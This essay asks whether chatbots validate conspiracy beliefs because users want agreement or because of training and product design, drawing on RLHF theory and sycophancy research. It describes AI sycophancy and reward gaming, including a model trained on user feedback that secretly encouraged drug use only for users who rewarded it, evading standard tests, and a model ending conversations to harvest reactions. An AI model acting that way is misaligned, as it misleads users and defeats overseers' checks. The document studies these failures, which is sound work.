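# Why chatbots validate conspiracy beliefs: user preference or design

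## What the question asks

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, is a program that answers people's messages with text from a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of human writing. When people bring conspiracy theories to chatbots, the chatbots sometimes agree, or treat the theory as better supported than it is. There are three main explanations. One is that people like to hear that they are right, and products follow what people like. Another is that companies train and configure their models in ways that produce agreement. The third is that people ask questions that already assume the theory, and the model answers them as asked. This can happen even if the user doesn't want agreement and the company hasn't chosen to provide it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments in which users disagree about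 the cause. Some blame a side effect of training, some a business decision to keep people engaged, and some the behaviour of users.

Suppose a man half believes in chemtrails, the theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals that a government secretly sprays. (They are condensation trails: water vapour from the engines freezes into ice crystals.) He asks a chatbot why the government won't admit what it is spraying on everyone. It might answer in any of these ways:

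- Validating: "Governments have hidden programmes like this before, and they have every reason to hide this one."
- Neutral: "Some people believe the trails contain chemicals, while officials say they are only water vapour."
- Correcting: "There is no spraying to admit; the trails are ice crystals that form when exhaust meets cold air."

His question is a leading one because it presupposes the belief it asks about. Kate FitzGerald of the Queensland University of Technology and her colleagues, playing a "casually curious" user, instead asked several chatbots "Are chemtrails real?", which leaves the matter open. The explanation from ordinary model behaviour depends heavily on this difference in wording.

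A conspiracy belief is the belief that a secret plot by powerful people explains an event, held against the weight of the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the last condition belongs in the definition. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, distinguish pejorative definitions, which include a defect such as insulation from evidence, from neutral ones, which cover any theory that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. Neither kind implies that the believer is ill. The pejorative sense suits this question better, because under the neutral one a chatbot that confirmed the Watergate cover-up would be endorsing a conspiracy theory, and that would need no special explanation.

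An answer validates a claim if it endorses the claim or treats it as more credible than the evidence allows. The second part of this definition covers some answers that look harmless, including the neutral one above. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which concerns people's own views and reasoning, describes a neutral chatbot as one that stays impartial and presents several perspectives. That approach is reasonable for a quarrel between friends but not for chemtrails, where the evidence lies almost entirely on one side and an even split between believers and officials makes the believers' claim seem more credible than it is. FitzGerald calls this "bothsidesing", which means setting false claims alongside legitimate information.

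In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judge the claim and the response separately. They label the claim as, for example, valid, refuted, contested or unverifiable, and sort the response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count agreement as inappropriate when the response fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Tactful silence about a refuted claim can therefore count as inappropriate agreement, while agreeing with a true claim does not.

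Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts it with telling users what is true and helpful. It is related to validation, but a single answer can validate a belief, whereas sycophancy is a pattern in how answers vary with the user. A model that wrongly told everybody, sceptics included, that chemtrails were real would validate the theory without being sycophantic.

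Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose calling a response sycophantic when it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue to a belief or preference, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. A leading question counts as a cue, and answering as though its premise were true counts as a shift, but warmth alone does not. A chatbot could tell the man that it understands why the trails worry him, then correct him, without being sycophantic under this rule. The shift is hard to establish, since one answer rarely reveals what the model would have told somebody else.

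### Validation, belief and return

Suppose the man gets the validating answer. His belief may grow stronger, and he may come back tomorrow with another question. Discussions of chatbots and conspiracy theories often treat validation, stronger belief and repeat use as the same thing, though none of them guarantees another. He might read the answer and remain as unsure as before. He might return because the chatbot is good at fixing his spreadsheets, or even because it corrected him and he found the correction informative.

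The evidence for each outcome is different too. Researchers can establish validation by comparing a chatbot's answers with what is known. To establish a change of belief, they have to ask people how confident they are in the belief before and after the conversation, preferably with a comparison group that talked about something else. Only usage records show whether people return. So a finding that people enjoy agreeable chatbots does not show that the chatbots changed anyone's mind, and a finding that a chatbot validates belief in chemtrails does not show that its users wanted that.

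The question is why chatbots give answers that validate conspiracy beliefs. Whether users believe those answers and come back also matters, because both can affect later answers. If validated users come back more often, and a company selects models by how often people come back, the product's answers will become more agreeable even if nobody at the company wants that. Engagement-optimised training means training or selecting models by how much people use them or return to them, instead of by ratings of single answers. It is hard to tell from outside how far companies do this. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.

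User preference covers what people choose, what they rate highly and what they come back to. These can differ, since a person may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and still gradually stop using a product that flatters. The preferences revealed by people's choices and ratings can also differ from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want from a chatbot. Most people would presumably say they want the truth about aircraft trails. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between what someone wants to hear in the moment, which may be agreement, and their long-term wellbeing, which that agreement may damage.

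### From user to answer

Before the man types his question, the company has chosen to train its chatbot towards answers that people rate higher. It starts with a model that can continue text and adjusts it through preference training, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, is trained to predict their comparisons. The company then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot towards the kind of answer that people favoured.

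In practice there are several such scores, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals cover. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

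Chatbots can learn to agree with users from automated judges as well as from user ratings. These judges are models that companies use to grade answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a criterion such as supportiveness or empathy can end up rewarding agreement. Whoever writes the criteria can therefore reward agreement by accident, without any user asking for it.

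The company makes further choices after training. It gives the chatbot a persona, which may be sober or playful. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It also decides whether the chatbot will remember earlier conversations, and adds safeguards that block or redirect some subjects. A default model is a chatbot as shipped, with no added instruction to agree or to challenge. Researchers often add such instructions in experiments, so the results show what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what ordinary users encounter.

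The man also influences the chatbot's answers. He chose this chatbot over others and worded the question. Afterwards he may rate the answer, and he may come back. His rating and whether he returns become data that the company may use to train or select the next model, so his reaction to one answer can influence later ones.

Both the company and the user shape some parts of this loop, such as memory. The company decides to store past conversations and show them to the model, but the user supplies what they contain. According to MIT's account of research on political conversations, earlier conversation made models mirror a user's perspective only if it revealed something about that perspective.

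Instructions also involve both user preference and design. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, separates a few hard rules from a larger set of defaults that users or developers can override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi lists that edition's rule against sycophancy as user-level, which makes it a default. A user who asks a chatbot to agree with them is therefore expressing a preference, but the company has already decided how far that request will work.

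A design choice is any decision about training goals, persona, instructions, memory or safeguards that the company could have made differently. It counts even if the company didn't intend to make the chatbot agree with users, or if the choice doesn't have the effect the company intended. For example, Anthropic says the written constitution it uses in training directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

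### A channel or a rival cause

Given this loop, "preference or design" is partly a false choice. If a company trains its model on users' ratings and does little else, the model will learn to agree with users or correct them, depending on which they reward. User preference then acts through training, so it makes little sense to treat the two as competing explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for their users' well-being, describes how preference labels that reward affirmation lead models to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes.

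A company might use the system prompt to instruct its chatbot to be mischievous and play along with conspiracy theories, even though its users don't care either way. Design would then be a rival cause to user preference, because the chatbot would validate these beliefs whatever users preferred. A change in their tastes would end the validation only if the company responded to it.

Real products probably fall between these cases. Users' preferences are mixed, so a company that wants to follow them still has to decide which ones to collect, such as a thumbs-up in the first ten seconds or a considered judgement a week later. The essay *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) sorts research on false chatbot output into supply (how messages arise) and demand (how people interpret and react to them). Shao concedes that these categories may similarly overlap, because users and AI systems produce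 some errors jointly as they exchange prompts and responses.

Here, a factor "drives" validation if changing it, while the others stay fixed, would change how often the chatbot validates. Some factors are easy to vary on their own. If two chatbots receive the man's exact message, any consistent difference between their replies comes from how the companies built and configured them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hold the user's message and its context fixed for this reason when they compare models. If one chatbot receives his leading question and then the open version, the difference between its replies comes from the wording.

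The effect of preference is harder to test. If we changed what the man secretly hopes to hear but kept his words, his stored history and the model the same, the answers would not change, because the model receives text and has no access to his hopes. The experiment would find that preference has no effect, but only because of how it was set up. Preference affects the answers through the product he picks, the way he phrases things and the ratings that shape later models. The useful comparison is therefore with the model the company would have trained if its users had rated corrections more highly. Since changing either preference or design could sharply reduce validation, there may be no neat way to divide the cause into percentages.

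Responsibility for the validation is a separate question from its cause. Writing about user feedback, OpenAI said it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". A company can accept that responsibility and still maintain, without contradiction, that the pressure towards agreement came from its users.

### Evidence from other subjects

Much of the research on agreeable chatbots covers other subjects, mainly personal advice, politics and clinical delusions. Its findings may well apply to conspiracy beliefs too, but each one needs a separate argument that it does.

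Press reports describe chatbots that affirmed a user's increasingly detached account of reality, but believing in chemtrails is not clearly a milder case of such delusion. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?*, a review of the literature, reports that people with a paranoid delusion almost always see themselves as the only target of the plot and usually hold the belief alone, while conspiracy theorists share theirs with others. The chatbot's task differs as well. If a user claims that his neighbours are poisoning him, there is no public record to consult, and the right response may depend on noticing that he is unwell. Claims about chemtrails have been published and rebutted for years, and a model that validates them has probably met the rebuttals in training but fails to use them.

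The line between conspiracy beliefs and delusions is not sharp. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a continuum, where the same idea can be a common misconception for one person and a delusion for another. The clinical distinction depends on how strongly the person holds the belief, how much of their mental life it occupies, and whether it impairs their functioning. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett go further, arguing that the usual reasons for treating delusions but not conspiracy beliefs as pathological do not hold up. Delusions and conspiracy beliefs both resist counter-evidence, so a finding about how a chatbot handles that resistance might apply to both, even if a finding about psychosis would not.

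The vocabulary here can be misleading. In a mathematical model that the trade publication PPC Land describes, "deluded" means that a simulated user has become 99% confident of something false, and does not imply illness.

Relationship advice raises a different problem because, as Li and colleagues note, advice often has no clear ground truth. The chatbot hears only one side of a quarrel, and it may be appropriate to tell someone that they were right to be angry, but not that the government sprays them from the air. People may also want different things in the two cases, such as comfort after an argument and confirmation of a theory. Sycophancy rates vary with the subject. In figures from Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships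 and 38% of those about spirituality.

Chatbots may validate conspiracy beliefs more or less often than they validate users seeking personal advice. Companies may train hardest against famous falsehoods, which would make validation rarer. But a user who distrusts official sources may reject the first correction and keep pressing, which would give the model more chances to agree. Evidence from other subjects can show that a mechanism exists, for instance that people sometimes rate agreeable answers above accurate ones, but measuring how strong it is for chemtrails requires evidence about chemtrails or a very similar belief.

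## The view that users' wish for confirmation is the cause

On this view, chatbots validate conspiracy beliefs because people who hold those beliefs want to hear that they are right, and companies want to keep them as customers. The philosopher Daniel Williams developed the underlying theory with political media in mind in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022). He argues that people look for justifications for what they already want to believe, and that suppliers compete to provide them.

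### A market for justifications

Williams argues that people value beliefs partly for reasons unrelated to truth. If beliefs were only tools for making decisions, as economists often treat them, nobody would turn down free information. But it is comforting to believe that your misfortunes came from injustice or bad luck, and sharing your group's beliefs shows your loyalty. Being wrong may also do very little harm. The man who half believes in chemtrails can't do much about aircraft trails whatever they contain.

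Wanting to believe something isn't enough to make a person believe it. Williams points out that no amount of money could get you to simply choose to believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that look to them like evidence, and he calls information that someone creates or selects for this purpose a rationalization. Someone who wants to deny having a drug problem will probably have to find excuses alone. But when many people want the same belief, others can supply reasons for it in return for money, attention or admiration. This doesn't require cynicism, since readers and publishers can both think the evidence supports what is published.

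A rationalization doesn't have to be false. Williams thinks partisan media use accurate information selectively more often than they lie outright. A chatbot can also use accurate information to rationalize a false belief. "Governments have hidden programmes like this before" may be roughly true of secret programmes in general, but it still helps the man believe in one that doesn't exist.

The evidence for such a market is mixed. People tend to choose media that share their views, but Williams concedes that this could also reflect a general confirmation bias or reasonable trust in sources that share their outlook. He puts more weight on research in which partisans paid to avoid the other side's arguments, which is hard to explain if they were after the truth. He also cites a study of people who had accepted a false claim that favoured their party. When fact-checkers persuaded them that it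 was false, their support for the party didn't fall, so the claim was probably never the reason for it. He calls the article speculative and leaves rigorous testing to later research.

Williams mentions conspiracy theories as beliefs that can be wildly wrong even though their holders find reasons for them, but the market he describes in detail is the one for party politics. Whether there is a similar market for chemtrail beliefs depends on whether people want to hold them or merely happen to, a distinction Williams draws. The man has a special reason to prefer a chatbot that agrees with him if the belief is part of belonging to a group that distrusts the government. If he has simply picked up a suspicion, he has no such reason and should be open to revising it. According to an interview in Nautilus' *What is misinformation doing to us*, people check whether a source is reliable when they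 want accurate beliefs, but are much more receptive when the information supports their favourite narrative.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown because adding to the supply changes little unless people want more. Misinformation was already cheap to make and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small and very active group consumes most of it, and its members differ from other users in traits such as low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online across the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. In LSE's *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022), Williams also observes that misinformation is a small part of most people's reading,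 and asks why so many people seem badly misinformed. Part of his answer is motivated reasoning.

The comparison between countries is good evidence against blaming supply, but it doesn't show that people want conspiracy theories to be true. People in a corrupt country have seen more real plots, so they may find another one plausible. "Demand" in this literature can therefore include honest suspicion as well as a wish for confirmation, and only the wish gives a company a reason to make its chatbot agree.

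Simon, Altay and Mercier also weren't trying to explain why chatbots are agreeable. They excluded the errors that models make when answering well-meaning users. They doubted that AI could tailor misinformation to individuals, partly because the models of 2023 had no direct information about their users. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations now have such information.

### From publishers to chatbot companies

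Roughly the same argument applies to chatbots. A user who gets an unwelcome correction may rate the answer badly or switch to a rival product. Bad ratings can influence the model through preference training, and lost users reduce the company's income. A company whose chatbot corrects people anyway faces both problems, while a competitor whose chatbot agrees with them gains the customers. The Stanford-led study reported in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) describes the result as "perverse incentives", since the feature that does harm also drives engagement.

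In some ways Williams's theory fits chatbots better than newspapers. A newspaper needs many readers who want the same belief justified, whereas a chatbot can produce a justification for one person at almost no cost, even if nobody else shares that person's theory. Williams also notes that people can't judge information before they have consumed it, so they rely on the reputation of whoever produces it. A chatbot that has been right about someone's tax return and their broken code has a better reputation than most conspiracy websites, which makes its agreement more useful as a justification.

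By the same reasoning, the chatbot can't be too agreeable. If the man notices that it agrees with everybody, its agreement stops counting as evidence and no longer helps him believe anything. On Williams's theory, he would want a chatbot that seems independent and happens to take his side on chemtrails. It might even have to contradict him on other subjects to keep up that impression.

The demand-side view is also weaker if only a small group seeks out misinformation, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argue. A company with a large and varied public would then lose little by correcting that group, and it might please everyone else. The view is stronger if it appeals to a wish that nearly everyone has. Most people enjoy hearing that their essay is good or that they were right in an argument. A model that learns from their ratings to agree about essays and arguments might then agree about chemtrails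 as well, even if conspiracy believers want nothing unusual. This seems to be the most plausible form of the view, but it requires the model to carry the habit from one subject to another, which depends on training rather than on what users want.

### Hall and Hart's experiment

Hall and Hart tested the general wish for agreement in *Does AI encourage lax thinking?*, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) summarises the experiment for the Korean blog Prism Agenda in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model in its default form.

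People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. The challenging chatbot's users felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater cognitive engagement, or effort spent reasoning for themselves. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

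The paper's full title also raises the possibility that people's liking for validation makes AI encourage lax thinking. According to Lee, who agrees with them, Hall and Hart lean towards that explanation. Lee argues that many small choices in favour of the agreeable answer add up to a default chatbot that makes people think less, even though nobody asks for one. Lee holds users half responsible.

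The result on reuse matters most to a company because it is the closest of these measures to losing a customer. A University of Michigan study in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* had a similar finding, as people whose reasoning the AI challenged were less interested in using it for similar conversations. But Hall and Hart asked about intentions after a single conversation, and Lee allows that a challenging chatbot might earn more trust over months of use. The result on learning has a similar weakness, because the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they later made better decisions.

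Lee infers from the default chatbot's results that today's products already tend to agree with users. That is plausible, but it rests on how people reacted, and similar reactions don't prove that the chatbots gave similar answers. People might have liked the default model because it was warm and fluent, even if it took their side less often than the validating one. Lee doesn't report how often each chatbot sided with participants, which would settle this. Lee also doesn't give averages or the size of any difference, so it is hard to know how similar the reactions were.

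### From liking to cause

Even if default chatbots lean towards agreement and users like them for it, that doesn't show that the liking caused the agreement. Hall and Hart varied the chatbot and recorded how people reacted, so they didn't test the demand-side view's claim that people's reactions changed the chatbot. A default model might be agreeable because its makers wanted a friendly persona or because it learned from a lot of polite human writing, and users could like it just as much in either case.

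Lee fills this gap with evidence about training, including a GPT-4o update that OpenAI did train using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, and users' tastes presumably hadn't changed in between. The model's behaviour changed because the company changed how it responded to those tastes. A defender of the demand-side view could reply that users supply the pressure and the company only decides how far to resist it. That may well be right, but it makes the users' wish one of two necessary causes, which is a weaker claim than the original one.

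Another of Lee's arguments is harder to dismiss. In simulated conversations with eight models, researchers at Georgia Tech found that an instruction not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut affirmations of delusional beliefs by almost three quarters. Lee argues that companies don't add such an instruction because users like a challenging chatbot less, so a company would find it hard to make one the default. This explains why a known and simple remedy might go unused, but there are more ordinary explanations. The researchers didn't test the instruction on real people, and a company might reasonably worry that it would make the chatbot needlessly contrary about everything else.

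The choice of subject also matters, because the participants were discussing their own relationships, where the belief at stake is often that they behaved well. Williams separates the wish to think well of oneself from the wish to hold the beliefs of one's group, and he uses the second to explain political media. Belief in chemtrails could draw on either. Somebody who wants a chatbot's sympathy after a break-up may not want it to validate a belief in chemtrails. People with strong conspiracy beliefs also don't seem to insist on agreement from every chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports that they tend to respond well to news chatbots programmed for balance. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because giving a refuted theory balanced treatment already amounts to validating it.

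### Tests with conspiratorial claims

In August 2025, Heterodox Academy, an American organisation that promotes open debate in universities, published an essay that comes closer to the subject. *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* says that the tendency to affirm is "mostly shaped by commercial competition and user choices". Its author simulated 2,400 conversations in which artificial users asked leading models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, about everyday matters such as travel, relationships and writing. The simulated user objected to the model's first answer, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether the reply to the objection showed hints of flattery. It found such hints in about 10% of replies from some models and more than 50% from others.

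In further tests, the simulated users pushed back with conspiratorial or implausible claims, such as secret water-powered engines and mind control through 5G phone networks. Between 3% and 20% of replies, depending on the model, offered validation or subtle affirmation instead of a direct refutation. Since even the worst model usually didn't validate these claims, the results give little support to the idea that chatbots simply agree with whatever users say. The tests were informal, and the figures are rough. The essay doesn't include the number of conversations that involved conspiratorial claims or mention any comparison of the judging model's ratings with those of human readers. "Subtle affirmation" could also cover a courteous opening followed by a correction, which wouldn't be validation in the sense used here.

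The figures are little help in explaining why the models affirmed anything, because a simulated user has no wish for confirmation and can't switch to another chatbot. Heterodox Academy bases its explanation instead on companies' incentives and a comparison of model generations: GPT-4.1 flattered users more often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 4 Sonnet more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The essay suggests that developers increasingly optimise their models on user feedback and may favour affirmation without intending to. That is possible, but successive models differ in many other ways that could also explain the increase. Even in the essay's explanation, users' choices affect the answers through what developers do with those choices.

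Demand alone doesn't easily explain the differences between models. The companies compete for much the same public, so if demand set the rate of validation, their models would probably validate conspiratorial claims about equally often. Instead, the highest rate was more than six times the lowest. A defender of the demand explanation could answer that the market is young and that the stricter companies will lose more users in time. That answer assumes that strictness is bad for business, and Williams himself has since argued that profit favours accuracy.

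## The view that training and product choices are the cause

Chatbots sold to much the same public validate conspiratorial claims at very different rates, which raises the question of what their companies do differently. According to the design view, companies train models on signals that reward agreement, give those signals too much weight, and then add instructions or memory that make the models more agreeable still. People who hold this view can accept that users enjoy agreement, but they argue that the company decides how strongly this enjoyment affects the answers and could have decided otherwise.

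Almost all the research on training uses trivia questions, personal advice, politics or ordinary chat, not conspiracy beliefs.

### How preference training works

Suppose the company asks raters, who may be paid workers or its own users, to compare two answers to the man's question about why the government won't admit what it is spraying. Answer A agrees with him and answer B corrects him. Some raters will pick A and others B.

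The company then trains the reward model to give every answer a score, r, that fits these choices. The usual method, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, relies on the Bradley-Terry model. This assumes that the probability of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

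The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns a gap t between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

When the company trains the chatbot on these scores, it has to limit how far the training goes, because a reward model only imitates the raters and gives some bad answers high scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes one version that won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons while people's engagement with it got worse. So the company subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best trade-off between score and penalty has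 an exact form, given in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024):

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π is the model's policy, the probability it gives to each possible answer y. The formula multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. β sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. If β is small, even a slight advantage in score makes an answer much more common. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), but they aim at the same optimum.

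In an invented example, raters favour the agreeing answer 55 to 45, which is a reward gap of about 0.20 (the natural logarithm of 55/45). The starting model agrees with the man 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β). With β = 1, the factor is 1.22 and the model ends up agreeing about 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 and it agrees about 65% of the time. The table also shows the results if the same raters were evenly divided or leaned slightly the other way.

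| Raters who choose the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | 17% | 3% |

The top row illustrates the design view, because the raters' preference is the same throughout and the company's choice of β decides how far training amplifies it. But the other rows support the demand-side view. If raters have no preference, no value of β produces more agreement, and if they lean towards correction, a low β almost eliminates agreement.

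The final rate of agreement also depends on the starting rate. With β = 0.1 and the raters from the top row, a model that initially agreed about chemtrails only 1% of the time would reach about 7%. Models may well start that low on famous theories, because their training data often includes rebuttals. Unlike the example, real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and answers differ in many ways besides agreement. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores.

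### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that raters lean towards agreement. The assistants they tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now outdated, but their analysis of the raters is still useful. They took 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so a lean of 55 to 45 is realistic.

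Sharma and colleagues also compared answers to 266 misconceptions. Human raters usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 was also less reliable on harder misconceptions, and for the hardest ones it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Difficulty was based on how probable Claude 2 rated each misconception, so chemtrails would presumably count as easy, and an obscure conspiracy theory that no one has rebutted would be harder.

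When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model preferred the agreeing answer 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had selected each one from thousands of candidates for its high score. Even so, a curt "there is no spraying" could easily score lower than a well-written falsehood during training.

The human raters in this test judged answers to somebody else's misconception and weren't allowed to look anything up. When they chose the agreeing answer, they had probably found it convincing or already shared the mistake. This weakens the view that user preference is the cause, because raters who were fooled can train a reward model to favour validation even if they had no wish to be told they were right. A company could reduce the problem by giving its raters time and a search engine.

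More recent figures suggest that people's lean towards agreeable answers is weak overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the lean also appeared in cases where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

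The datasets differed more sharply when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. These categories don't separate out conspiracy theories. But the contrast suggests that the preferences a company measures depend on whom it asks, what it shows them and what it tells them to judge, all of which the company chooses.

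### How optimisation amplifies a lean

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before this stage of training. They made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. This version consistently picked less sycophantic answers. Both versions had learned from the same human judgements, so the difference came entirely from the researchers' choice to add the request.

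Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why optimisation can either increase or reduce agreement with false beliefs. They consider messages in which the user states or implies a false stance. One of their examples is a question about why so-called experts lie about climate change, so the man's leading question would count. They prove that training increases agreement with the false stance exactly when agreeing answers carry more of the exponential weight, exp(r/β), than correcting ones. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) If the company optimises only lightly, agreement increases when agreeing answers have the higher average score.

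That average can differ from what a majority of raters want. In another made-up example, raters favour the agreeing answer 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, and reject it 95 to 5 in the tenth because it is absurd. Averaging the logarithms of these odds gives about −0.11, so corrections get the higher average score even though raters usually preferred agreement. Something like this could happen with chemtrails. Raters might mildly like a sympathetic hint about secret government programmes and strongly dislike an outright claim that aircraft are poisoning people. Training would then suppress the outright claim but could still make the hint, which also validates the belief, more common.

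Under heavy optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. If a few agreeing answers are persuasive enough to score exceptionally high, a company that optimises hard enough can increase agreement even though corrections score better on average. The invented table can't show this because it has only one agreeing answer and one correction. With many answers, the company's setting can sometimes affect whether agreement rises or falls, as well as by how much.

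Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward gaps are by taking factual questions and either adding a mistaken suggestion from the user or having the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40%, and in those cases training would push the model towards the error.

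The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple way to optimise without further training. As they increased the number of candidates, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The prompts were mostly quiz questions, and nobody has published the same measurement for conspiracy theories, although it would take fairly few resources.

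As a remedy, the same paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false stance. In the example with 55% of raters favouring agreement, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the gap and leave the model where it started, at 20%. A company that can do this and doesn't has made a design choice. But it would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement. A detector might miss an answer like "some people believe the trails contain chemicals".

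### Training on users' own reactions

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users who click a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on users' ratings produces more sycophantic models, because a person who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that matches it. If they are right, replacing paid raters with users would increase validation even if both groups had the same general preference for agreement.

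An older experiment shows how far training on users' reactions could push a chatbot towards agreeing with them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about politics, the chatbot had to work out the user's opinion from the question. It often agreed with the user even before training, and by the end it agreed with the most extreme views. The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward agreement, so the experiment can't show whether real people would.

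Their most interesting result came from therapy-style conversations, in which users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy didn't detect the difference.

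One objection to the demand-side view is that a company with a broad public would lose little by correcting the small group that seeks out misinformation. But a model trained on individual ratings could validate chemtrails for users who reward validation and correct the theory for everyone else, without anyone at the company deciding to please conspiracy believers. It is unknown whether this happens in real products. Believers would have to reveal their views in what they write, and a leading question reveals them quite well.

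There is also some evidence from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a trial in which a company trained versions of its chatbot to attract "Love" reactions and randomly assigned users to one of them or to the original. Users left more of these reactions when training gave the reactions more weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which is different from agreeing with a false claim. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions also began to end conversations unnecessarily, presumably because people tend to leave a friendly reaction to a goodbye.

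### The GPT-4o update

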